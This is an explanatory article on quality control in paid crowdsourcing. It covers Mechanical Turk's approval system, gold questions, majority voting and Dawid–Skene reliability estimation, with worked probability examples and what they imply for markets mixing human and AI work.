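# Quality control in crowdsourced human work, and its lessons for markets that mix people and AI

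## Paid human computation and what a buyer of work can check

Human computation means organising people to do parts of a task that computers do badly or that need human judgment. Paid human computation usually runs through a website, where someone with a large job splits it into small pieces and posts each one with a price for strangers to do. Typical jobs include labelling images, translating or transcribing text, and offering opinions or ideas, according to *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of research on giving work to large, open groups of people. The survey attributes the difficulty of quality control to the crowd's members, whose abilities, interests, aims and equipment are unknown and vary widely.

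Amazon began testing Mechanical Turk, the best known of these markets, on 2 November 2005 and closed it permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Two young researchers, Ekaterina Damer and Phelim Bradley, launched Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, in April 2014 because they were frustrated by how hard it was to get good data (Oxford University Innovation, 2017). Newer firms sell AI companies material for training their models. One of them, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day to help produce it, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In all of these markets, buyers have to decide whether the work they received was worth paying for, usually without meeting the person who sent it.

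### How a microtask market works

The requester is the person or firm that posts tasks and pays for them. The worker is the account holder the requester pays, though another person or a program may do the task.

Amazon's documentation for Mechanical Turk described a requester with 10,000 images to sort into categories. The job became 10,000 microtasks, which Amazon called Human Intelligence Tasks, or HITs. Each was small enough for a worker to finish in a web browser, and hundreds of workers could do them at once. The requester paid in advance, but Amazon deducted the price of a task and its own fee from the prepaid balance only when the requester approved a result, as Amazon's *How It Works* explains.

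Workers browsed a list showing each task's title, description, reward and time limit. Amazon warned requesters that workers would skip a task if the reward seemed too small for the effort. If a worker accepted a task but didn't finish it in time, it went back on the list for someone else. A worker who found a task too hard could return it without harming their rating. The requester had up to 30 days to approve or reject a submitted answer, and doing nothing counted as approval. Amazon took no part in the decision, according to its *FAQs* for workers. A worker with a grievance could write to the requester, who might not reply.

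Amazon gave workers and requesters different guidance on when work could be rejected. The workers' FAQs listed a wrong answer as a possible ground. In *Approving and rejecting work*, Amazon told requesters to reject work only when a worker was clearly making no effort, since a wrong answer might come from unclear instructions or an honest misreading. Approval therefore didn't mean that an answer had been verified. The requester might have checked it, or the deadline might simply have passed.

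Each decision also went into the worker's approval record, which other requesters could use to screen workers. Amazon gave the example of requiring an approval rating of 95% or more. According to Amazon's *QualificationRequirement* documentation, the system showed a rating of 100% until a worker had submitted 100 tasks, because a single rejection would otherwise move a short record by many points. A newcomer whose first 40 submissions were all rejected would therefore have met the 95% requirement. Amazon's remedy was a second requirement of more than 100 approved tasks. Established workers had a lot to lose, and Amazon told requesters that most of them "zealously guard their approval rating".

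The weak point in this process is the review. A person needs perhaps ten seconds to categorise an image, and a requester who wants to be sure of the answer needs about as long to check it. Checking all 10,000 images would take nearly 28 hours, about as long as doing the job alone. Quality control in crowdsourced work is largely the search for checks that take less effort than redoing the work.

### Three properties of a submission

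"Good work" covers three properties, and a submission can have some of them without the others. A submission is correct if it matches the truth or the standard the requester has set. It adds information if the requester learns something new from it. It has the claimed origin if it came from the source the seller named, such as an adult in Ohio, a qualified nurse, or simply a human being.

Let T be the truth the requester wants, M what the requester already has, such as a model's output, and A the worker's answer. The answer adds information about T when P(T | M, A) differs from P(T | M), meaning that seeing A changes the probability the requester should assign to T even after taking M into account.

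Suppose a requester has a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand, and a model that is right 80% of the time. The model answers yes, so the probability of yes is now 80%. A worker who copies the model's answer leaves that probability unchanged. Another worker examines the question herself and is right only 70% of the time, but her errors are unrelated to the model's. If she answers yes, the probability of yes rises to about 90%; if she answers no, it falls to about 63%. The requester should therefore pay for her answer rather than the copy, even though the copy is more accurate.

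Any one of the properties can hold without the other two. For example, a requester might run a photographed receipt through text-recognition software, get a total of £14.20, and then pay a person to read the receipt independently. If the worker runs the same software and pastes in £14.20, the figure is correct, but the requester already had it and no person read the receipt.

Labels can be informative even when they are all wrong and the worker is not the account's owner. Suppose someone with medical training rents a nurse's account and marks a chatbot's replies to patients as safe or unsafe. He judges each reply well but mixes up the two buttons, so every label is reversed. A requester who notices this can flip the labels and learn a lot from them.

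Knowing the origin of an answer does not show that the answer is correct or informative. A worker can be who she claims to be and still click the first option on every image. Her answer is wrong whenever the first option is wrong, and her answers carry no information about the images because she would have clicked the same option whatever they showed.

Prolific guarantees that submissions come from humans, but not that the answers are accurate or useful. Under the scheme in its *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, the company credits a researcher with double the cost of any submission that its own bot checks flag as non-human. Researchers get no credit if the checks miss a program.

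Amazon named Mechanical Turk after a chess-playing figure that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1769 and toured around Europe. Audiences thought it was a machine, but a chess master hidden in the cabinet was playing the games. Requesters now worry that machines are doing the work they are paying people to do.

### What a requester can check, by kind of task

When a task has a single right answer, such as transcribing the total on a receipt, the requester can check any particular case by looking, and can check a sample to estimate the accuracy of the rest. Some errors are visible even to a requester who does not know the answer. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, give the example of a photo of a tree labelled a strawberry, which is plainly wrong whatever species the tree is. Cost limits how much a requester can check, and they also note that a team that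 had the truth for every item would not need labels. If the answer is right, it hardly matters whether a person or software produced it, unless the requester wanted a human reading to test the software against.

Work that calls for expert judgment, such as rating a medical reply, is harder for the requester to check. For example, a patient asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe together, and the requester pays a doctor to grade the reply. The requester usually cannot judge whether the grade is right, because they hired the doctor for expertise they lack. A second doctor costs as much as the first, and if the two disagree, the requester cannot easily tell why.

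Harvey and colleagues sort faulty labels by their source, and four of their five sources fit this case. The doctor may have ignored the instructions (error). The instructions may not have explained what counts as a good reply (ambiguity), or the patient's message may not contain enough information to decide (impossibility). The grade may also depend on the doctor's own values, such as how much caution to prefer (subjectivity). Retraining or dismissing the doctor helps only with error. Clearer instructions fix ambiguity and often subjectivity, while an impossible item needs repair or removal. A requester who treats every disagreement as a worker's mistake will punish people for the requester's own bad instructions. A requester who cannot judge the grade relies on the doctor's licence instead, so the grade's origin matters here as a stand-in for competence.

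An attitude survey has no external truth to check answers against. If the question is whether a respondent trusts the courts, the right answer is whatever that respondent thinks, so two people who disagree may both be answering correctly. The requester can include an attention check, which is an item that any careful reader should answer in one set way, and can look for contradictions between answers. These checks give some evidence of how carefully someone answered, but they cannot show that the attitudes belong to the person named on the account.

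Origin matters more for such personal reports than for any other kind of task. A transcription is still useful if a program produced it, but a reported attitude is not, because it no longer describes anyone in the sample. Harvey and colleagues call this fifth source of faults "identity", meaning that the content may look fine but the wrong kind of annotator made it, as when AI-generated ratings stand in for human preferences. Guntuku (2026) observes in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* that much of what science claims about people now rests on online studies, which assume that a human produced each response.

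A researcher has to ask people to establish that a model's answers match the population's. If they did match, the survey would still come out right, but the researcher could have run the model directly without paying any respondents.

Some tasks also depend on who the workers are. A study of American voters goes wrong if respondents live elsewhere, or if one person fills in the form ten times under different names. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon took a worker's location from the mailing address the worker had supplied.

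Open text, such as an image caption, an advertisement or an account of a bad day at work, has many acceptable answers, so there is no answer key to check it against. Harvey and colleagues point out that agreement between workers, the usual check on labels, is not necessarily meaningful for tasks that produce new material. Two good captions can differ in every word, and two identical paragraphs are grounds for suspicion. Somebody has to read the text, and fluent prose is weaker evidence of effort now that language models can write it. The importance of a text's origin depends on its use. A shop can use a good caption from any source, but an account of a bad day is a personal report, so it matters who wrote it.

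### Provenance, gold questions and redundancy

An answer alone is poor evidence of who or what produced it. A requester who cares about this needs provenance, a record of who or what did the work and how, which can include an identity check or a keystroke log. The need is greatest in a mixed market, where people, people using AI, and AI agents all supply or buy work. Some research teams already choose from a similar mix of labour. The annotators and managers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed described having to decide for each project whether to use human experts, crowdworkers, AI or some combination.

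A requester can judge the content of the work by mixing in gold questions, which are tasks whose correct answers the requester already knows. Amazon's *Create a qualification requirement that workers have achieved at least 80% accuracy* describes a version used before the main job, in which the requester posts tasks with known answers, records each worker's score, and opens later tasks only to those who scored 80% or more. Gold questions work against spam, meaning answers that workers submit for pay with little or no effort. They suit transcription far better than medical grading, where the "known" answer is another expert's opinion. Questions about attitudes have no correct answer for the requester to know in advance.

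Redundancy means giving the same task to several workers and combining their answers, for instance by majority vote. It needs no answer key, but the requester has to pay for every answer, so getting five answers for each of 10,000 images takes 50,000 payments. It also depends on the workers answering separately. Amazon told workers not to share a task's content or their answers with other people, and limited how many tasks they could do in a day, partly to ensure that they were using their "independent, human judgement". When workers collude, the requester treats shared or coordinated answers as independent. Agreement can also mislead without collusion, as Harvey and colleagues warn, because workers who misread a vague instruction in the same way will give the same wrong answer.

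## 2004–2011: Repeated answers, voting and estimates of worker reliability

In 2003, two years before Amazon began testing Mechanical Turk, thousands of people started labelling images on the web for no pay by playing the ESP game. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) presented the game as a way to label images without relying on the weak image-recognition software of the time.

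The game paired two players at random, showed both the same image and gave them no way to communicate. Each player typed guesses at what the other was typing. Once both had typed the same word, the game stored it as a label and moved on. The image was all the players had in common, so the easiest way to match was to type something about it. If a pair shown a handbag matched on "purse", that became a taboo word for the image. Later pairs had to find another word, so each image gathered several labels.

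In four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. The game accepted a label once one pair of players agreed on it. Von Ahn and Dabbish then showed 20 well-labelled images to 15 people who had never played. On average, these raters thought 1.7% of the labels had nothing to do with the image.

Agreement between partners was good evidence only because they could not coordinate. Von Ahn and Dabbish worried that a popular website might tell players to type "a" for every image. They started games at 30-second intervals so that friends could not log in together and be paired, and they required partners to have different internet addresses. A sudden drop in the average time to agreement would suggest that many players were using the same strategy, and the game could then pair players with recordings of earlier sessions. Players could gain only points by cheating, whereas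 the paid workers who later shared answers earned money by doing so.

### Counting people and programs as voters

Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, in *reCAPTCHA* (2008), applied the same principle to transcribing old books. A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, typically by asking visitors to read distorted letters. reCAPTCHA showed each visitor two distorted words from scanned pages: a control word, for which the system already had the correct answer, and a word that text-recognition software had failed to read. If a visitor typed the control word correctly, the system treated the visitor as human and counted their reading of the unknown word as a vote.

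Each person's reading counted as one vote, and the readings from two text-recognition programs counted as half a vote each. A reading needed 2.5 votes to win. Together, the programs could supply at most one vote, so the system never accepted a reading typed by fewer than two people. About 68% of words needed only two human responses.

reCAPTCHA correctly transcribed 99.1% of 24,080 words from the *New York Times* archive, compared with 83.5% for standard text-recognition software. It made 216 errors, while the professional transcripts that von Ahn and colleagues used as their benchmark had originally contained 189.

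Some control words came from earlier visitors' answers. If the first three people to read an unknown word agreed with each other and differed from both programs, that word became a control word for others. An attacker might try to plant false answers this way. Von Ahn and colleagues called this infeasible because a program would first have to guess three control words, with odds of about one in 10<sup>15</sup>. That calculation covers only programs that guess. People could read the control words correctly and still agree on a false answer for the unknown one.

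### How many non-experts equal an expert

Researchers wanted to know whether paid workers, who had less reason than players to enjoy the task, gave good answers. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested five language tasks for which they already had expert answers. They posted the tasks on Mechanical Turk and collected ten answers for each item, 21,690 in all, for $25.82, or about 0.12 cents per answer.

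| Task | Items | Ten workers combined | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a headline | 100 | 0.69 correlation with experts | 0.60 for a single expert |
| Rate how similar two words are | 30 | 0.952 correlation with earlier ratings | 0.958 in a previous study |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 800 | 89.7% correct | 91% and 96% agreement between experts |
| Decide which of two events came first | 462 | 94% correct | No expert figure for this version |
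| Pick the meaning of "president" | 177 | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best software |

On the last task, the workers disagreed with the experts only once. Nine of the ten workers correctly rejected the official answer, which labelled an Egyptian president as the head of a company.

The study's best-known result, that four non-experts match one expert, comes from the headline task alone and is an average across that task's rating scales. Snow and colleagues averaged the ratings of two workers, then three, and so on, until the average agreed with the expert panel as well as a single expert did. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise took nine, and even ten were too few for fear.

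The headline task also had no correct answers independent of the experts' ratings. A single expert's ratings correlated with those of the other experts at only 0.60, so the workers were matching a fairly loose agreement among experts about the emotional content of headlines.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

For questions with two possible answers, the usual way to combine responses is a majority vote. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, set out how much this helps. Suppose five workers answer independently and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all five are right, if exactly four are, or if exactly three are:

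0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837

The multipliers 5 and 10 count the ways to choose which one or two of the five workers are wrong. If each worker is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 83.7% of the time. A majority of three is right 78.4% of the time, and it takes fifteen workers to reach 95%. If each worker is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, to 32% for a majority of five.

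Now suppose three of the five workers copy their answers from one source, which is also right 70% of the time. Their three identical votes always form a majority, so the other two workers can never change the result.

| Where the five answers come from | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Five independent workers | 83.7% |
| Two copies of one source, three independent workers | 78.4% |
| Three copies of one source, two independent workers | 70.0% |

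In the last case the requester pays for five answers and gets the accuracy of one. The vote count also becomes misleading. If the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, a unanimous vote from five independent workers is right 98.6% of the time. If three of the five answers come from one source, there are only three separate opinions, and a unanimous vote is right 92.7% of the time. When the copied answer wins by three votes to two, the losing side is right 70% of the time, because two independent workers disagree with one source. A requester who knew which answers were copies could count them as one vote and raise accuracy to 78.4%.

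Copying need not be deliberate: workers who consult the same website, or different AI models that make the same mistakes, produce the same arithmetic.

Collecting more answers costs money, even when workers are honest and answer independently. Sheng and colleagues found that when workers are right 90% of the time, going from three answers to eleven brings little benefit, and that buying extra answers is generally more worthwhile for selected uncertain items than for everything. In *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (2011), Ipeirotis gave a rule of thumb for requesters who want labels to train a model. He recommended spending the money on new examples, with one worker on each, if workers are at least 85% accurate, and paying several people to label the same example if accuracy is around 60–70%.

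A plain majority vote also gives every worker's answer equal weight. If three workers are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time, so the requester would do slightly better by using only the best worker's answers.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Snow and colleagues gave better workers more weight, using expert answers to measure each worker's reliability. In the simplest version of their rule, a worker with accuracy *a* gets a weight of log(*a* / (1 − *a*)). Someone who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20 and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one worker at 90% can outvote five at 60%. A worker who guesses at random gets zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no". A fuller version that tracked each kind of mistake separately raised accuracy by about four percentage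 points on the sentence task and three on the ordering of events.

That approach needs a supply of known answers. Without them the problem looks circular, because judging the workers requires the true answers, and finding those requires knowing which workers to trust. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) had offered a solution long before crowdsourcing. It dealt with errors in patient records, where the true value may never become available.

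Their model describes each worker by a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true answer and a column for each answer the worker might give. Each entry is the probability that the worker gives the column's answer when the row's answer is true. *How Much Spam Can You Take?* (Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff, 2011) reprints figures from the original paper for one of five anaesthetists who assessed 45 patients on a four-point scale. This anaesthetist was right about 83% of the time overall, but put more than half of the patients who were probably in category 4 into category 3. The overall accuracy does not show this tendency. The category 4 estimate is rough, however, because very few patients were in that category.

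The procedure alternates between estimating the workers and estimating the answers:

1. Start with a guess at the true answer to every item, usually the majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as the truth. Count how common each true answer is, and compare each worker's answers with the guesses to fill in the confusion matrices.
3. Go back to the items. For each possible truth, multiply how common it is by the probability that each worker would have given the answer they did. Rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.
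4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three workers label 20 photos as cats or dogs.

| Number of photos | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 1 | dog | cat | cat | cat |
| 2 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 4 | dog | cat | dog | dog |
| 4 | dog | dog | cat | dog |

The majority vote gives ten cats and ten dogs. Judged by that vote, A labelled one cat as a dog and got every dog right. B and C got every cat right, but each labelled four dogs as cats.

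On one photo, A said "dog" while B and C said "cat". If the photo shows a cat, the chance of these three answers is 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.10. If it shows a dog, the chance is 1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Cats and dogs are estimated to be equally common at this stage, so the probability of a dog is 0.16 / 0.26, or 62%. B and C say "cat" so often that their two votes together count for less than A's one. In the next round the photo counts as 0.62 of a dog and 0.38 of a cat, which improves A's record and worsens B's and C's. The probability of a dog rises to 84%, then 93%, and keeps rising towards 100%.

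The growing confidence comes from the same 60 answers, without anyone looking at the photo again. If A misread the photo, the calculation will produce the wrong answer with just as much confidence.

Copying does more damage here than in a plain vote. In the earlier example, three of the five workers copy one source, so the opening majority vote always matches that source and the first set of matrices shows the copiers as perfect. The two honest workers agree with the source only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 when both are right, plus 0.3 × 0.3 when both are wrong), so they look barely better than random guessers. The procedure then gives the copiers all the weight, and a requester who paid by estimated reliability would reward them for copying.

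Vuurens and colleagues compared majority voting with the Dawid–Skene procedure in a simulation, with five possible answers to each question and workers of varying honesty. When everyone was competent and honest, majority voting was right 84% of the time and Dawid–Skene 83.7%. As spam increased, Dawid–Skene was more accurate until spammers made up about 60% of the workers, after which majority voting was more accurate. Dawid–Skene did best against workers who repeatedly made the same mistake, because a confusion matrix can capture that pattern.

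### Separating bias from error

A requester still has to decide from a confusion matrix whether to keep a worker. The error rate is a poor guide because it can rank a lazy worker above an honest one. Ipeirotis described a project to separate pornographic websites from those suitable for a general audience, which made up 85% of the total. A lazy worker who marks every site as suitable without looking is wrong 15% of the time, while an honest worker who judges each kind of site correctly 80% of the time is wrong 20% of the time.

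A useful worker can also have a high error rate. The project had four ratings, from general audience (G) through parental guidance (P) and restricted (R) to pornographic (X). The chief executive of AdSafe, the advertising company involved, was stricter than everyone else. He rated 80% of G sites as P and every P site as R. If 85% of sites are G and 5% fall into each other category, he is wrong 73% of the time. His strictness is consistent, though, so a requester can correct for it. A site he rates G or P is certainly G, and one he rates X is certainly X. Only his R is ambiguous, since the site is equally likely to be P or R.

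Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010), in *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, built this distinction into a score. They separated bias, which a requester can correct, from error, which no correction can remove. The calculation has three steps:

1. Translate each answer the worker gives into probabilities for the true answer, using the worker's confusion matrix and how common each true answer is.
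2. Work out the expected cost of those probabilities. If every mistake costs 1, this is the chance that two independent draws from them would differ. It is zero when the answer settles the matter and high when the answer leaves several possibilities open.
3. Average the cost over all the worker's answers and compare it with the cost for a spammer, whose answers have nothing to do with the truth:

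Quality score = 1 − (worker's expected cost / spammer's expected cost)

A worker scores 1 if the right answer can always be worked out from theirs, even if every answer they give is wrong, and 0 if their answers give no information about the right one. The medically trained man who mixed up the "safe" and "unsafe" buttons would therefore score well.

In the two-category example, the lazy worker's answer of "suitable" leaves the requester's probabilities unchanged at 85% and 15%. The expected cost is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, the same as for any spammer, so the score is 0. When the honest worker answers "suitable", the probability that a site is suitable rises to 96%, and when the worker answers "pornographic", it falls to 59%. The average cost is about 0.198 and the score is about 0.22, so the honest worker now ranks above the lazy one. The strict executive scores about 0.81 despite being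 wrong on nearly three-quarters of the sites.

The requester can also give some mistakes more weight than others. Showing a family brand's advertisement on a pornographic site may do far more harm than wrongly blocking a harmless site.

The score does not account for what the requester already has, so a worker who pastes in output from the requester's own model can still score highly.

### The assumptions behind the calculations

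Voting and the two reliability methods work best when most workers try to answer well. In the cat-and-dog example, if "cat" and "dog" were swapped throughout the estimated truths and the rows of the matrices, the result would fit the workers' answers equally well. The opening majority vote determines which of the two versions is produced, and it will be the wrong one if most of the workers are consistently wrong.

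The calculations also assume that one worker's mistake does not make another's more likely. Copying breaks this assumption, and so can a difficult task. Suppose workers are right 95% of the time on half the photos, which are easy, and only 45% of the time on the other half, which are hard. The average worker is right 70% of the time. Five workers voting separately get almost every easy photo right, but only 41% of the hard ones. Overall the majority is right 70.3% of the time, so the requester gains almost nothing from the four extra answers, although nobody has copied. Sheng and colleagues explicitly assumed that a worker's accuracy is the same for every item.

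Finally, the methods assume that every item has a true answer. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) is mainly a criticism of this assumption, based on a review of 346 papers on data labelling from 2020 to 2025. It argues that the field has treated people as faulty sensors, so statistical models record real differences of view as mistakes. It cites findings that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group, and that men's judgements of whether a street is safe do not reflect the risks that women experience.

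Suppose seven men and three women rate 100 photographs of streets. Everyone agrees that 30 streets are safe and 30 are unsafe, but all the men call the other 40 "safe" and all the women call them "unsafe". A majority vote records those 40 streets as safe. Dawid–Skene starts from that vote, so it estimates that the men never make mistakes and that each woman mislabels 40 of 70 safe streets. Each woman said "unsafe" 70 times, and the majority called 40 of those streets safe, so the correction for bias treats her "unsafe" as a 57% chance that the street is safe.

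Removing suspected spammers can have a similar effect, because many filters flag workers who disagree with the rest. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports that spam filtering distorts the distribution of labels.

The objection has little force against receipts or scanned words, where somebody can check the page. Some disagreement is also uninformative, because a worker clicking at random disagrees with other people too. A requester who kept every unusual answer as a point of view would be paying for spam. Consistency helps to distinguish a point of view from random clicking. The three women in the example agree with each other on every street, which random clickers would not. Munir and colleagues point to methods that model each annotator separately, or that use written reasons to distinguish real agreement from low effort. They also warn that agreement may be insincere, since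 workers who fear losing pay may give the answer they think the requester wants.

Many tasks fall in between. Vuurens and colleagues studied ratings of how relevant a document is to a search, which depend on the reader's background and understanding of the query. Researchers still usually assume one best answer, because they need a standard for comparing search engines.

Sheng and colleagues had already pointed out in 2008 that a majority vote discards information about uncertainty. They proposed keeping a weighted copy of the item for each answer it received, so that a street with seven votes for "safe" and three for "unsafe" could enter the training data as both. A seven-to-three split over a blurred receipt gives some indication of how likely a reading is to be correct. The same split over the street may mean that seven people would feel safe there and three would not, in which case asking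 more people would not show that the three were wrong.

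## 2008–2013: Spam and questions with known answers

Voting and reliability estimates depend on most workers making an effort. In *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) described an early experiment in which many workers didn't. They paid workers 5 cents per article to rate Wikipedia articles on a seven-point scale and write down what would improve them. Experienced Wikipedia administrators had already rated the same 14 articles, so the researchers could compare the workers' ratings with theirs.

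Fifty-eight workers supplied 210 ratings in two days. Nearly half of their comments (48.6%) were useless, such as "None" or one sentence pasted under every article. Sixty-four ratings took less than a minute, probably too little time to read the article. Using both signs, Kittur and colleagues flagged 58.6% of the ratings as suspect. Most of these came from a few unusually active workers. Eight people submitted 73% of the suspect ratings, about eleven each, while the average worker submitted fewer than four ratings in total.

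In a second round, Kittur and colleagues had workers answer four questions with checkable answers before rating the article. Workers had to count its references, images and sections, and give four to six keywords that summed it up. Useless text fell to 2.5% of responses. The share of ratings finished in under a minute fell from 30.5% to 6.5%, and the median time rose from 1 minute 30 seconds to 4 minutes 6 seconds. The correlation between workers' and administrators' ratings rose from 0.50 to 0.66, but with only 14 articles, a rise of that size could easily be due to chance.

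The questions were meant to make a believable fake take as long as honest work. Someone who has counted the references and chosen keywords has more or less read the article, so rating it honestly takes little extra effort. The questions also showed workers that someone intended to check their answers. But workers chose whether to take part, so spammers may simply have skipped the second round, and the experiment can't separate this effect from the other two.

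### Tasks that attract less spam

Eickhoff and de Vries, in *How Crowdsourcable is Your Task?* (2011), studied which tasks spammers choose. One task, familiar to most workers, was to decide whether a web page was relevant to a search query. The other, which was unusual, was to judge whether a page suited children of different ages and answer a short survey about guiding children's searches. They identified cheaters by hand and found 38% on the familiar task and 2% on the unusual one. Adding gold questions cut these figures to 29% and 1.5%, so the type of task made much more difference than the gold questions did. Novelty may not explain the whole difference between the tasks, because the unusual one paid 5 cents and the familiar one 2 cents.

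In a follow-up, *Increasing cheat robustness of crowdsourcing tasks*, Eickhoff and de Vries (2012) used a rule to identify cheaters instead of their own judgement. They counted a worker as a cheater on a set of ten judgements if the worker disagreed with the majority at least half the time or got an easy question about the page's language wrong. They then varied the relevance task, with gold questions in every version.

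| Version of the relevance task | Cheaters | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| One page, ten queries | 28.4% | 3.2 hours |
| One query, ten pages | 21.9% | – |
| Ten random pairs of page and query | 18.5% | 5.2 hours |
| Random pairs, approval rating of at least 99% | 17.7% | 7.6 hours |
| Random pairs, workers who passed a trial task | 12.2% | 144 hours |
| Random pairs, US workers only | 5.4% | 160 hours |

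Random pairs inconvenience every worker, who has to open a new page and think about a new query each time, but they are worse for spammers, who profit from repetition. Eickhoff and de Vries also saw more cheating when they posted tasks in batches of ten or more, and suggested splitting large jobs into small batches. Excluding most of the world's workers reduced cheating the most, but it lengthened a job from five hours to nearly a week.

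These percentages depend on the rule, which can misjudge honest dissenters and workers who copy each other, as any majority vote can.

Asking for written reasons can also deter spammers, if the reasons have to be specific. *Investigating Factors Influencing Crowdsourcing Tasks with High Imaginative Load* (Vliegendhart, Larson and colleagues, 2011) asked workers to imagine a file-sharing program, guess which files its users would have, and explain one of their guesses. Across five versions of the task, with 50 assignments each, the researchers rejected only two assignments for blatant cheating. When they asked about the files in general instead of one particular file, some workers pasted the same explanation into every task or wrote things like "That's what people share".

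Vliegendhart and colleagues first screened workers with a preliminary task. They then offered 405 assignments to the 81 people who passed, but only 10 assignments were complete a day later. When they opened the task to everyone, the quality of the written answers did not drop.

### How gold questions work

Gold questions, which have known answers, suit jobs such as sorting 10,000 images, where the requester can't make the work novel and asking for an essay about each image would defeat the purpose. CrowdFlower, which passed requesters' jobs on to Mechanical Turk and other labour platforms, built tools for adding gold questions.

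The requester first has to choose the gold questions. A good one has an answer that no careful person would dispute, because ambiguous questions penalise honest workers. Dai and Brydon proposed automating the choice in Google's *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units*, a patent application from March 2012. Their system picks items based on workers' responses and accuracy. It later drops items that prove too subjective, and older items, which workers may have come to recognise. This saves labelling by hand, but if the accurate workers all make the same mistake, it becomes part of the answer key.

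The balance of gold answers matters too, because some lazy workers give the most common answer every time. If eight out of ten gold answers are "no", a worker who always clicks "no" scores 80%.

Requesters often use gold questions both in a quiz before the job and during the job itself, where they look like any other item. The quiz shows that a worker can do the task, but not that they will keep trying afterward. Because workers can't tell which items in the job are gold questions, they risk being caught if they relax on any of them. If a worker's score falls below a set threshold, the requester can stop them from continuing and discard their answers.

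Finally, the requester can tell workers when they get a gold question wrong and explain why, so that an honest worker who has misread the instructions can improve. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* took this further by showing workers which items were gold. In the final version, the boxes workers drew around objects in images were 7% more accurate than without visible gold. But feedback also reveals which question was the test, so the requester can't use that question on the same worker again.

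### What a pass mark lets through

Suppose a requester sets ten yes-or-no gold questions, with equal numbers of each answer, and requires workers to get at least eight right. Someone clicking at random can answer in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. Of these, 45 have exactly eight correct answers, 10 have nine and 1 has ten, so the chance of passing is 56 / 1,024, or 5.5%.

For a worker with accuracy *a*, the chance is:

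P(pass) = 45*a*⁸(1 − *a*)² + 10*a*⁹(1 − *a*) + *a*¹⁰

An honest worker who answers 85% of questions correctly passes 82% of the time, while a model that answers 95% correctly passes 98.8% of the time.

| Pass mark | Random clicker | Honest worker, 85% accurate | Model, 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 out of 10 | 5.5% | 82.0% | 98.8% |
| 9 out of 10 | 1.1% | 54.4% | 91.4% |
| 10 out of 10 | 0.1% | 19.7% | 59.9% |
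| 16 out of 20 | 0.6% | 83.0% | 99.7% |

The test is good at removing random clickers. If 300 clickers and 700 honest workers apply, about 16 clickers and 574 honest workers will pass, so fewer than 3% of those admitted will be clickers. But the requester will also turn away 126 honest workers, nearly a third of everyone who fails.

Raising the pass mark to nine out of ten keeps out more clickers, but almost half of honest workers then fail. Doubling the test to twenty questions and keeping the 80% pass mark cuts the clickers' chance of passing to 0.6% without making the test harder for honest workers, but the requester has to pay for ten more answers it already knows.

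Gold questions measure whether answers are accurate, but not who or what produced them. A worker who pastes in the model's answers is more likely to pass than one who honestly does the work, and raising the pass mark from eight to nine widens the gap from 17 percentage points to 37. This may not matter to a requester who only wants accurate labels. But if the requester already has the model, the test is counterproductive because it favours copies of the model's answers over independent judgements.

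### Making gold questions by introducing errors

Feedback uses up gold questions, and large jobs need a lot of them. CrowdFlower responded with programmatic gold, which Oleson and colleagues described in *Programmatic Gold* (2011). The method takes items with known correct answers and introduces the errors that workers typically miss.

Suppose workers have to check whether a web address belongs to a particular restaurant. The requester would:

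1. Collect some restaurants and confirm their correct addresses.
2. Run a small trial and look at the mistakes workers make. Perhaps they accept the website of another branch, or a page on a review site.
3. Write a rule for each mistake, such as "replace the address with that of another branch".
4. Apply the rules to the confirmed restaurants. Each altered item has a known answer, "no", and a ready explanation: "This is the same chain, but a different branch."
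5. Mix the altered items with unaltered ones, whose answer is "yes".

With 200 confirmed restaurants and five rules, the requester can create up to 1,000 "no" questions without researching more restaurants. The requester can also choose how many of each type to use, so that workers who always give the more common answer don't pass.

Oleson and colleagues found that programmatic gold reduced the manual work of running jobs and improved the quality of the results. But it only tests for mistakes the requester has thought of, and workers may spot an altered item because it looks odd.

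### How many gold questions to use

Each gold question a worker answers takes the place of a real one. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (2013), Liu, Steyvers and Ihler worked out the best balance between the two for numerical estimates, such as guesses at prices.

In their simplest model, a worker's estimate is the true value plus a personal bias plus random noise. Someone who tends to guess £5 too low will do so on the gold questions too, so the requester can measure the bias there and correct the worker's other answers. Let ℓ be the number of questions each worker answers and *k* the number that are gold. The average squared error of the final estimates is proportional to:

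(1 + 1/*k*) / (ℓ − *k*)

As *k* grows, the numerator shrinks because more gold questions give a better measurement of bias, but the denominator also shrinks because fewer answers are left for the real items. The best *k* is roughly the square root of ℓ.

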